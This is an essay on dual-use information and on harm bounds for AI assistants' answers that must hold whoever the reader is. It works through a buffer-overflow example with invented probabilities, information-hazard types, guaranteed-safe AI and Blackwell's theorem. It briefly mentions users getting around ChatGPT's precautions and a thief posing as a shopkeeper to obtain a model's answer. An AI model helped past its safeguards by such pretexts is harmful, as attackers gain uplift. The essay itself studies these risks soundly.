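# Dual-Use Information and Harm Bounds That Ignore the Reader's Intent

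## What a harm bound on text is, and who the readers are

Dual-use information is true information that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. It is common in chemistry, microbiology and computer security, and in AI assistants' answers to questions about them. A harm bound is an upper limit, under stated assumptions, on the probability or expected amount of harm from a text. Engineers have long used similar bounds for bridges and aircraft, and in the last few years a group of computer scientists has been trying to obtain them for AI systems. The harm from a text is hard to bound because it depends on who reads the text.

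Take an explanation of the buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds of security flaw in software. A program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory, a buffer, for incoming data, such as a name typed into a form. If the programmer forgot to check the data's length, an overlong entry runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory next to it. That memory may hold the program's record of which instruction to carry out next, in which case an attacker who chooses the entry's contents can change the record and take over the program. Introductory computer security courses teach this much because a programmer who understands it knows to check lengths.

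Suppose that four people ask an AI assistant about buffer overflows and get this exact explanation. The first is a student preparing for an exam. The second is a malicious novice who wants to break into a former employer's network but cannot program, and the explanation leaves him with nearly all of the work still to do. The third is a malicious expert missing one piece of knowledge. She has broken into networks before, using stolen passwords, and has noticed that a program on her target's server crashes when it receives too much data. She learns from the explanation that such a crash can be a way in. The fourth is a malicious expert missing nothing, who has written such attacks for years, has one ready, and learns nothing from the explanation.

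A question may not show which kind of reader is asking it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to handle such requests, compares two prompts that ask for exactly the same information but differ in apparent intent.

### Harm bounds in words and symbols

A reader type describes a reader's aims, prior knowledge and means. Safety analysts already use such types. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates the yearly harm from an AI assistant by following "novice actors", and one of its inputs is the number of hazardous requests a novice would carry out in a given time. The resulting figure covers novices, so an analyst worried about experts would need another calculation.

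H(y, θ) is the probability that a reader of type θ does serious harm after receiving text y. This probability is absolute, so it includes any serious harm the reader does, whether or not the text caused it. No answer is written y0, so H(y0, θ) is the probability of serious harm when the same reader asks and gets nothing. A harm bound for one reader type is any number B with H(y, θ) ≤ B.

A reader-blind bound is a harm bound that someone computes from the text alone. It therefore has to hold for every reader type that the model allows. If Θ is the set of those types, a reader-blind bound B(y) satisfies

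H(y, θ) ≤ B(y) for every θ in Θ,

and the smallest number that will do is the maximum of H(y, θ) over Θ. The type at which H reaches this maximum is the worst-case reader.

Some invented figures show how the definitions work.

| Reader type | Aim | What the reader lacks before reading | H(y, θ), invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | pass an exam | the explanation | 0 |
| Malicious novice | break in | nearly every skill | 0.001 |
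| Malicious expert missing one piece | break in | one fact, which y supplies | 0.05 |
| Malicious expert missing nothing | break in | nothing | 0.1 |

The smallest reader-blind bound here is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 however many students ask. An average over readers, by contrast, depends on who asks. If a million people ask, among them 1,000 malicious novices, nine experts missing one piece and one expert missing nothing, the expected number of serious incidents is 1,000 × 0.001 + 9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.55. This total can also serve as a harm bound for the whole million answers, but only if the number of each kind of reader is right, and those numbers can't be determined from the text of the explanation.

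A bound on harmful text concerns what a model writes, while a bound on harm concerns what happens afterwards, which H(y, θ) measures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model, given a fixed prompt, writes something that a classifier or a human moderator labels harmful. The simplest way is to draw many answers, count the harmful ones and apply a standard confidence interval. By the formula they use, if none of a thousand answers is harmful, the true probability is below about 0.53%, at 99% confidence. Their own method searches the tree of possible continuations and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds, which gives a lower bound that holds with certainty. The label, 0 or 1, depends only on the text, so the explanation gets the same label whether the student or the expert reads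 it.

Some evaluators do consider the reader. Under the dual-use rubric of *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for how well models answer information-seeking questions, a response scores zero if a harmful actor is measurably closer to their goal after reading it. The rubric doesn't specify which harmful actor, and the score for the buffer-overflow explanation depends on that. The explanation qualifies for the full mark because it stays conceptual and an attacker would have to supply every implementation step. It also qualifies for zero, because the expert who is missing one piece is plainly closer to her goal after reading it. *CyberDualEval* (2026) introduces a score for how much a response reduces the remaining effort toward misuse. Its 430 tasks on software vulnerabilities each have three phases, which run from analysis to a working exploit. The remaining effort also depends on who is asking.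 The novice has a great deal left to do, one of the experts needs a single missing fact, and the other needs nothing more.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Much of the interest in harm bounds for AI comes from a framework called guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to cover several related research agendas. They are dissatisfied with testing, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and users still found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They would like AI to become safer the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper defines a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee that three components produce together.

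The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. Formally, it takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some unknowns cannot be assigned a defensible probability. For an assistant, the action is giving the answer y, and what comes next includes whether a break-in occurs.

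The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, for example that the probability that this answer causes a serious break-in stays below one in a million. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) insists that such a specification must concern effects in the environment, since a rule about inputs and outputs cannot express physical safety. Such a specification is hard to write for chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a robust rule against a chatbot giving "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world.

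The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, according to the world model. Its output may be a formal proof or a weaker result, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Either result depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a hundred steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each, that is about 90%.

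Under the definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, "conservatively overapproximate" them. To over-approximate is to allow for more possibilities than will really occur, so that any error falls on the safe side. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks. Both will miss the same attack once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if they fail on the same attacks. Someone who does not know how the failures are related, and who wants a bound that is sure to be true, has to use one in 100. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, apply this reasoning to security rules for AI agents by computing upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold whatever the correlations between the uncertain parts.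 The safety case built on novice actors follows a looser version of the same policy. It acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, and argues that an analyst can make every one of them conservative.

### From over-approximation to the worst-case reader

A program that controls a power grid acts on the world directly when it opens a switch, but text acts only through people. An explanation of buffer overflows, for example, does nothing until somebody reads it and acts, or sets software to work on it. A world model for text is therefore mostly a model of readers. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues more generally that a world model used as a guardrail must include the human social world, because the consequences of an AI system's output depend on how people behave.

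Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection. They suggest treating people as nondeterministic instead. The world model then lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier has to confirm that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. If an assistant's user is anonymous, the set includes what the student, the malicious novice and each of the two experts would do. Confirming the specification for all of them means showing that H(y, θ) ≤ B for every θ in Θ, which is the definition of a reader-blind bound, and the worst-case reader determines its value. Dalrymple's plan for the ARIA programme included an adversarial search for the worst-case resolution of whatever the model leaves undetermined, which for a text means a search for the most dangerous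 reader.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, and ask how to bound its probability when several theories of the world fit the evidence and nobody knows which is right. To be certain that the true probability of harm lies below some threshold, one can use the highest probability that any of the theories gives. If the theories differ about who is reading, the one in which the reader is a malicious expert may well set the bound. They then relax this rule by weighting each theory by its plausibility given the data, and prove that a bound of this kind holds with enough data, as long as the true theory had some prior weight. But the relaxed rule needs relevant data, and a text contains no data about its reader.

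The definition of guaranteed-safe AI does not require assuming the worst-case reader. It requires over-approximation only where feasible, and it allows ordinary probabilities wherever someone can defend them. A developer with reliable data on who is asking could use the average of 1.55 incidents per million answers. A developer could also leave malicious experts out of Θ, but the whole guarantee would then depend on the assumption that no readers are malicious experts. The worst-case reader applies when someone wants a guarantee, has no evidence about who is reading, and is unwilling to assume that none of the readers are dangerous.

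Researchers have mostly aimed these guarantees at problems other than dual-use text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm, compared with staying silent, by more than a set margin. Its theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor and does not cover deliberate misuse by humans. Ammann's revised thesis for ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), directs the programme toward verified software, hardware and control systems, with cybersecurity first. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than the "general-purpose chat API", until rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. Both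 projects measure harm against a baseline in which the AI stays silent or does nothing, and y0 is that baseline here.

An assistant that answers strangers must account for all four readers. Can a harm bound that holds for all of them be low enough to be meaningful while the assistant still gives useful answers? If not, how much would a developer need to know about the reader to do better?

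## What makes information dual-use

Learning about a reader can lower a harm bound only if the harm depends on the reader, and some harm from true information would happen whoever read it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the standard catalogue, defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The buffer-overflow explanation can only enable harm, but Bostrom also gives an example of information that causes harm by itself. A mother is on her deathbed, and her only son has died in a distant war. She dies in peace if the letter bringing the news is slow, but spends her last days in despair if it arrives in time.

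An information hazard is only a risk of harm, so the label doesn't imply that the world would be better off without the information. *Information hazards are risks of harm, not necessarily net harm*, a comment in an online discussion, points out that the benefits may outweigh the harm even when both occur. People can also apply the label too broadly. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* suggests "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody can name a specific danger, and advises against applying the plain term to all biological research.

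### How hazardous information travels

Bostrom sorts hazards in two ways, by how the information passes from one person to another and by the kind of harm that results. He distinguishes six modes of transfer:

- Data: specific details create the risk, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- Idea: a general idea creates the risk without any details. The explosion of the first atomic bomb showed every government that such a bomb was possible.
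- Attention: someone points to a fact that is already public. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Japan inferred from the Geneva protocols' public repudiation of biological weapons that Western powers thought them useful, and started a programme of its own.
- Template: people copy an example, such as a bad role model or a competitor's way of organising a firm.
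- Signalling: the act of communicating reveals something about the person who does it. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves.
- Evocation: the manner of telling does the harm. A vivid description of an event can set off mental processes that a dry account leaves dormant.

The mode affects which readers matter. The idea of a fission bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared weapons designer needs, but it is useless to almost everyone else. Drawing attention to a weakness mainly helps people who already want to attack but would otherwise face a long search for the best way to do it. For an evocative text to do harm, the reader only has to be susceptible to it.

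An AI assistant can also turn one mode into another by giving the data to someone who has only an idea. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) attributes the dual-use potential of language models to their ability to retrieve knowledge, explain it and apply it to a scenario, using any further information the user supplies.

### Harm without ill will

Bostrom's other classification, by effect, has more than twenty types. The table below takes seven of them, with his examples.

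| Type of hazard | Example | Must the reader mean harm? | What else about the reader matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | A burglar learns when a family will be out | Yes | Skill, and other knowledge, such as where the money is |
| Competitiveness | A job applicant knows more than a rival and gets the job | No | Ability to use the knowledge |
| Knowing too much | Two Soviet doctors know how Stalin's wife died | No | Nothing |
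| Ideological | A believer learns that scripture commands drinking sea water, and obeys | No | Other beliefs |
| Spoiler | A football fan hears the score before watching the match | No | Not knowing the score already |
| Embarrassment | A central bank publishes transcripts of its meetings, and members stop voicing dissent | No | What the reader might think of the speaker |
| Neuropsychological | A flashing scene in a 1997 cartoon sends 685 Japanese children to hospital | No | Sensitivity to flashing light |

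Bostrom classes the burglar, the job applicant and the doctors as adversarial cases, so the term covers more than ill will. The applicant wants a job and wishes nobody harm. The doctors' knowledge put them in danger because of what other people wanted. They had refused to sign a certificate attributing an apparent suicide to appendicitis, and a court later sentenced them to death in a trial supposedly about something else.

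Honest error can involve the same knowledge as a crime. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, recounts that US police arrested three people in the first half of 2014 for making the poison ricin. One wanted to kill a romantic rival and another a pregnant woman. The third was a curious university student who was in psychological distress and apparently meant no harm to anyone. Competence doesn't prevent error either. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* lists accidents by professionals. In one, discovered in 2015, the United States had sent out live anthrax instead of inactivated anthrax in 575 shipments over a decade.

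True information can even hurt a group whose members all mean well and reason correctly. In another of Bostrom's examples, hundreds of fans driving to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a two-in-three chance of remembering the correct way. Suppose the first two cars turn right, but the third driver remembers the way as left. Two recollections outweigh one, so she also turns right, and everyone behind her reasons the same way. The first two drivers are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, in which case the whole queue follows them and gets lost. If thick fog had hidden the cars ahead, about two thirds of the fans would almost certainly have arrived.

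A developer who could read every user's intentions could therefore refuse the burglar, but would still spoil the match for the football fan and answer the curious student. The online comment on net harm similarly argues that if nobody were malign or careless, most information hazards would disappear, but a few of Bostrom's types would remain. Checking intent addresses malice but not carelessness, so if the probability of harm, H(y, θ), counts accidents as well as attacks, it can be high for a well-meaning reader too.

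### Falsehoods, secrets, private data and objects

Dual-use information is narrower than Bostrom's category because it must be useful to someone with a harmful purpose and to someone with a legitimate one. People also confuse it with several things that call for different remedies.

Dual-use information is useful to both students and attackers because it is true. False information can also do great harm, for instance by persuading patients that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but correcting it removes the danger without depriving honest readers of anything useful.

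A secret is information that few people have, whatever they could do with it. The date of a surprise party is a secret but is no use to an attacker, while introductory courses teach buffer overflows, which attackers can use, to anyone who enrols. Publishers and governments also cannot easily make a public fact secret again. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

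Private data is about a particular person, who has a claim to it whether or not anyone misuses it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has separate rules for the two. Its rule on privacy lets a model give out a mayor's office telephone number and forbids it to give out her personal one. Its rule on "information hazards" uses Bostrom's term in a much narrower sense, mainly for detailed, actionable steps toward illicit or dangerous activities. Where information has both harmful potential and legitimate uses, the rule allows neutral facts and excludes step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the main changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters.)

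Dual-use objects are the oldest category, and the one for which governments built their controls. The standard example is ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used to make bombs, and whose supply Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate. An inspector can count sacks of fertiliser, trace them and take them back. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, observes that a failure to control an object on one occasion need not be permanent, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be recalled once it is out. Someone who shares information still has it, and so does everyone the recipient passes it to. The set of possible readers in a harm bound, Θ, therefore has to include people who never asked the question, since even a well-meaning teacher who asked it may put the answer on a public website.

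### Definitions and hard cases

OpenAI, too, calls information dual-use if it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Almost everything meets that definition. Forge points out that people have always known scissors can be used to stab, and that a category based on mere possibility would be too large to regulate. He calls an item dual-use if weapons were not its main purpose and there is either a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. The risk and the threat vary with time and place, and Forge gives the example of scissors, which are dual-use between the airport security screen and the baggage hall.

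Language researchers have tried to define dual use by intent. For *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) asked people who work on language technology about a draft definition, which covered any task that someone can intentionally use for a harmful purpose besides its main application. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 56% agreed with the draft, but a majority also found it too vague and wanted "task" and "harmful" defined. The final definition is the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts whose developers had no harmful intent. It excludes unintended harm, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tools whose main use the researchers consider harmful, such as software that predicts reoffending.

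Kaffee and colleagues wrote that definition for researchers filling in an ethics checklist, and it suits that purpose better than it suits a harm bound. If a teacher and a burglar write the same explanation of buffer overflows, word for word, only the teacher's version can be dual-use under it, though both would have the same effect on any reader. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) objects more broadly that attention to researchers' intentions misses the risks that arise as their work circulates and other people repurpose it.

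Four ordinary texts show where the definitions come apart.

A toxicology table lists the doses at which substances become dangerous. Poison-control staff and factory safety officers need it, but a poisoner could use it to choose a poison. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help users get around unjust rules, counts knowledge as dual-use if someone could extract it from a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different context. The table meets that test. It would probably also score zero on *WildSEEK*'s rubric, which marks down answers that name specific chemicals precisely enough to substantially narrow a wrongdoer's search. Under Forge's definition, whether the table is dual-use depends on whether anybody nearby is likely to poison people. A pharmacist who misreads a unit in the table can also kill a patient by accident.

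Details of a software flaw, once published, help administrators repair their systems, but they also help attackers who hope to break in first. Few other kinds of information can be used to cause harm with so few additional resources. Lewis and colleagues contrast a flaw in a banking program, which a single person could exploit, with nuclear weapons, which only a large, state-like organisation could build even with perfect knowledge. Nobody can withdraw the published details, but the flaw becomes less dangerous as administrators install the repair.

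A list of past security failures can be hazardous even if every incident on it has been in the newspapers, because it draws an adversary's attention to weaknesses he might have overlooked. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. The *Model Spec* gives a more everyday example. It says a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, although a thief could get the same answer by claiming to be a shopkeeper. OpenAI concedes that this isn't ideal, but argues that avoiding all knowledge with a possible bad use would be impractical. It treats the thief's deception as misuse by a human, and can take action against his account.

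A sensible definition of dual-use information requires more than the possibility of misuse. A poisoner could use a cake recipe, but it wouldn't help them in any way that matters, because baking isn't the hard part of the crime and any other cake would do. The recipe can still be an information hazard. Bostrom's temptation hazards include a vivid description of a fine wine that reaches a recovering alcoholic, and a good description of chocolate icing might similarly tempt a diabetic.

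### The text or its readers

The cake recipe and the published flaw differ in their contents, which matter to the classification, but classifying them also requires some assumption about who is reading. Lewis and colleagues find no "bright lines" around information that could only be used for harm. The same biological information, they argue, can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a would-be terrorist who lacks the money, equipment or hands-on skill to use it. Their advice on disclosure therefore depends on the likely attackers. If the only likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, defenders can share an easily discovered danger widely, because those attackers probably know it already. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, publishing the same fact may help them solve a problem they couldn't solve alone.

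Lewis and colleagues also compare hazardous knowledge to a puzzle. Each piece is less dangerous when more of the others are still unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous.

The benefits depend on people too. Evans calls dual-use potential relational because research on a virus leads to vaccination only if manufacturers, regulators, clinics and many others do their parts. He also calls it positional because public safety depends partly on would-be attackers lacking a capacity that others have. On this account, changing the institutions around a piece of research can change its dual-use potential, even if the research itself stays the same.

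Treating "dual-use" as a property of text can still be practical. A rubric or an automatic filter has to work from the text, and the readership of a public answer barely changes from day to day. But this shorthand is easy to apply too broadly. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for removing selected knowledge from language models, defines a dual-use concept as one that is beneficial or harmful depending on context. In its instructions for tagging prompts, a question about bypassing firewalls is labeled "computer networks", which would also cover a lot of ordinary computer science coursework.

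More exactly, a text y is dual-use for a set of reader types Θ if it helps at least one type in Θ toward a legitimate end and makes serious harm by at least one type in Θ more likely, so that H(y, θ) > H(y0, θ) for that type, where y0 is no answer. The buffer-overflow explanation is dual-use for the four readers who asked for it, because it teaches the student and gives one of the experts a fact they lacked. It isn't dual-use for a set containing only the student and the expert who lacked nothing, because it adds nothing to what that expert can do. The smallest reader-blind bound for that set is still 0.1.

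## Why a bound covering every reader must count the malicious expert

That bound of 0.1 comes entirely from the expert, who learns nothing from the explanation, so a blank page would get the same bound. A bound that must hold for every reader can therefore be true without giving a developer any information about the text. The remedy is to count only the harm that the text adds. The bound then depends on a different expert, one who is missing only one fact.

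The figures below give each reader's probability of doing serious harm with no answer and with the buffer-overflow explanation. They are again invented, and are larger than the earlier ones to make the differences easier to see.

| Reader type | No answer, H(y0, θ) | Explanation, H(y, θ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious novice | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Malicious expert missing one piece | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
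| Malicious expert missing nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

### Counting all harm

H measures absolute harm, which includes harm that the text did not cause. The argument against a reader-blind bound on absolute harm has four premises:

1. The bound must hold for every reader type in Θ, so it is at least the largest value of H(y, θ). (If Θ is infinite there may be no largest value, and the supremum, the smallest number that no value exceeds, takes its place.)
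2. Θ contains a malicious expert who already has everything the crime requires.
3. No text makes her less likely to do harm, because she can ignore it.
4. No text makes any other reader more dangerous than she already is.

The first three premises imply that B(y) ≥ H(y0, expert) for every text y, including a blank page. In the example, every text's bound must therefore lie between 0.90 and 1, and the fourth premise fixes it at exactly 0.90. A finished program for breaking into the server would also get 0.90, even if it made the novice forty times as dangerous. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but so high, or so nearly equal for all texts, that it cannot guide a decision.

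Suppose a safety specification requires the probability of a serious break-in to stay below one in a million, whoever is asking. An assistant can't meet this requirement even by refusing to answer, because a malicious expert can break in without its help. A verifier that applied the specification literally would reject every possible output, including an empty one.

The second premise is false for some harms. There may be no fully equipped expert for an attack that nobody has ever managed. If H counts only that attack, and the best-prepared group in the world would succeed with probability 0.0001 on its own, the bound for a blank page is 0.0001. A text that raised the group's chances to 0.2 would have a much higher bound. So a bound on absolute harm can be informative about crimes that are still beyond everyone's reach, but not about break-ins, which many people already know how to commit.

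### Counting only the harm a text adds

Marginal harm, or uplift, is the harm expected from a reader who has read the text minus the harm expected from the same reader without it, H(y, θ) − H(y0, θ). By this measure, the fully equipped expert has zero marginal harm. The worst-case reader is the expert missing one piece, whose expected harm is 0.60 with the text and 0.10 without it, so the smallest bound that covers every reader is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

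Unlike the bound of 0.90, this one can rank texts. A blank page gets 0. A vaguer answer, which says only that programmers should check the length of their input, might raise the expert's chances from 0.10 to 0.12 and so get 0.02. But it wouldn't explain why the length matters, which is what the student needs for the exam. The argument that a low marginal bound costs the student something has five premises:

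1. The bound must hold for the marginal harm of every reader type in Θ.
2. The text is useful to the student only if it teaches a certain fact.
3. An attacker needs the same fact for a serious crime.
4. Θ contains an expert who has everything else the crime requires, lacks this fact, and will not get it without the text.
5. She will understand the fact and use it.

If all five are true, the bound for a useful text is at least the full difference the fact makes to the malicious expert. A developer can lower the bound by leaving out the fact, but then the student doesn't learn it either.

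The average harm can still be tiny. Suppose a million people ask, including ten malicious novices and one malicious expert of each kind. The explanation then adds 10 × 0.002 + 1 × 0.50 + 1 × 0 = 0.52 serious incidents per million answers, or about one per two million. The bound for a single answer is 0.50, almost a million times as high, because it must hold even for the one answer that goes to the expert who is missing a piece.

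The premise that some expert lacks exactly what the text teaches has a precedent in privacy research. In 1977 the statistician Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can guarantee this in general. They illustrate the problem with a database of women's average heights by nationality. Suppose a woman's exact height is private, and someone has been told she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The tip reveals little by itself, but combined with the published average it reveals her height, even if she isn't in the database.

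The general proof constructs such a tip by deriving a random-looking string from the answers an analyst will learn from the database, then using the string to encrypt the private fact. Somebody who holds only the encrypted fact has almost no better chance of guessing it than before, but anyone who also gets the database's answers can reconstruct the string and decrypt the fact. The construction needs some technical conditions, chiefly that the answers are hard to guess in advance. In ordinary cryptography the intended recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but here nothing distinguishes the legitimate user from the adversary, and both get the same answers. "The obstacle is usefulness itself," as Dwork and Naor put it. They concede that the adversary in the proof is "arguably contrived". They prove only that a reader missing exactly the right piece is possible, which is much weaker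 than proving that one is likely to ask.

Privacy researchers responded by replacing the absolute guarantee with a relative one. Under differential privacy, which Dwork and McSherry defined in 2006, any output of the database must be almost as likely if one person's record is left out. This resembles the move from absolute to marginal harm, but it works better for databases than for explanations. One person's record has little effect on an average over thousands of people, so a small amount of random noise can hide it and leave the average useful. In an explanation, the fact that the malicious expert lacks may be the main thing the student needs to learn, so hiding it would defeat the purpose of the lesson.

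### What Blackwell's theorem adds

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that comes close to implying that every text helps some reader. It concerns a single decision-maker who is uncertain about the state of the world, receives a signal, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of the signal is how much it raises that expected payoff.

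One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other just by adding noise. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, three conditions on a pair of signals are equivalent:

- The worse signal is a garbling of the better one.
- Every strategy that is possible with the worse signal is also possible with the better one.
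- Every ideal decision-maker, whatever her prior beliefs and aims, finds the better signal at least as useful.

Erasing any text produces a blank page, so a blank page is a garbling of every text. By the theorem, an ideal reader therefore does at least as well on average with a text as with a blank page. More importantly, an informative text is not a garbling of a blank page, so by the converse, some reader does strictly better with the text in at least one decision problem.

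The decision problem that a piece of information helps with need not be one that anyone has in mind. In an example from the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a reader must guess which of two equally likely states is true. A clue that is right three times out of four raises her chance of guessing correctly from 1/2 to 3/4. A second, independent clue of the same quality is informative but doesn't help her. If the clues agree, she follows them. If they disagree, she is back to an even guess. Overall she is right with probability 9/16 + 1/2 × 6/16 = 3/4, the same as with one clue.

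The second clue can matter a great deal to someone who can also choose not to act. Suppose an attacker knows of two ways into a building, only one of which works. Success is worth 1 to her, getting caught is worth −4, and staying at home is worth 0. After one clue, she has a 3/4 chance of picking the right way in, so she expects 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 4 = −1/4 from trying and stays at home. Two clues agree with probability 5/8, and when they do, they are right nine times out of ten. She then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 from trying, so she goes ahead. The second clue has raised the probability of a successful break-in from 0 to 5/8 × 9/10, or about 0.56.

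Blackwell's theorem guarantees that every informative text helps with some decision problem, but not that the problem involves a crime. In the textbook's proof, each signal allows a reader certain patterns of behaviour, which are ways of matching her actions to the state of the world. If the better signal allows a pattern that the worse one does not, a theorem of geometry gives a set of numbers that separates this pattern from everything the worse signal allows, and the proof uses those numbers as the reader's payoffs. These payoffs need not match anyone's actual aims, harmful or harmless. Deriving a harm bound from Blackwell's theorem therefore requires the further premise that the text helps with at least one harmful decision problem.

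The theorem also allows for answers that help one reader and not another, since it ranks two texts only if one is a noisier version of the other. Suppose a server crashed because of a faulty memory chip, a full disk or an unchecked buffer, each equally likely. A technician has to decide whether to replace the chip, and an attacker has to guess whether the cause was the buffer. Each would be right two times out of three by always guessing "no". A report that reveals only whether the chip is faulty makes the technician right every time. If the chip is faulty, the attacker knows that the buffer was not the cause, but otherwise she has an even guess, so she is still right only 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of the time. (An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* has the same structure.) Unlike the technician, the student of buffer overflows needs the same fact as the attacker.

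Even the report on the chip could lead some conceivable reader to do harm. An attacker who goes ahead whenever the odds are at least even would attack after learning that the chip is sound. A guarantee that covers every aim a reader might have is therefore hard to provide. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) measures how much an observation can improve an adversary's guess about any function of a secret, and this measure is zero only if the observation is statistically independent of the secret.

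### Readers who are deterred, misled or confused

Both versions of the argument assume that some readers do not become less dangerous when they learn more. Blackwell's theorem supports a slightly different claim, that learning more does not make an ideal reader worse off by her own standards. If she cares about the consequences of failing, learning more can make her less dangerous without making her worse off.

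Suppose an attack has an even chance of working, and that success is worth 1 to the attacker and failure −0.5. Without more information, she expects 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 from attacking, so she attacks. Now she reads a report that correctly predicts, three times out of four, whether the attack will work. If the prediction is unfavourable, she expects 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125 from attacking and stays away. If it is favourable, which happens half the time, she expects 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 and attacks. The report therefore helps the attacker, raising her expected value from 0.25 to 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125, but it also reduces the harm, because the probability of a successful attack falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

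This weakens the premise that no text makes the fully equipped expert less dangerous, but it doesn't remove her from the bound. An attacker who cares only about success and doesn't mind a failed attempt would attack no matter what the report predicted. Her payoff is the probability of harm, so for her the two claims are equivalent. A reader-blind bound has to cover her even if she is the only such reader, unless the developer has some reason to exclude her.

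Texts can also mislead. A clue that is right three times out of four misleads the reader the fourth time. The value of a signal is an average over all the messages it might send, but a harm bound usually concerns one particular text. Even an accurate account of how burglars once entered a bank might lead the next burglar to a door that the bank has since bricked up. Still, a text can bring the bound on absolute harm below 0.90 only by deterring or misleading every fully equipped expert in Θ, which a lesson on computer memory is unlikely to do.

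Another complication is that other people respond. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out that when moving first is an advantage, the second player is worse off if she can see the first player's move. They prove that almost any game can have a negative marginal value of information for a player, unless there are restrictions on how the game may change. In computer security, administrators respond to a published flaw by repairing their systems, so attackers as a group may end up worse off than if nobody had published it. But administrators can't respond to an answer that an assistant gives one person in private, because they don't see it.

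Real readers also differ from Blackwell's ideal one. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, note that his analysis applies to people who maximise expected utility and know exactly how the signals arise. Such people can ignore any information that doesn't improve their decisions, so information never has negative value for them. But ambiguity-averse people, who dislike unknown odds, may prefer not to have the information when the odds are only partly known. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite an experiment in which information had a negative value for most ambiguity-averse subjects. A malicious novice might similarly be discouraged or confused by an explanation he only half understands.

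These findings limit what anyone can conclude about readers in general. The marginal argument requires only one competent reader who learns a fact she lacked and uses it. It would hold even if the explanation discouraged most of the attackers who read it, because a low average harm across readers would not reduce the maximum.

### Cake recipes and contrived attackers

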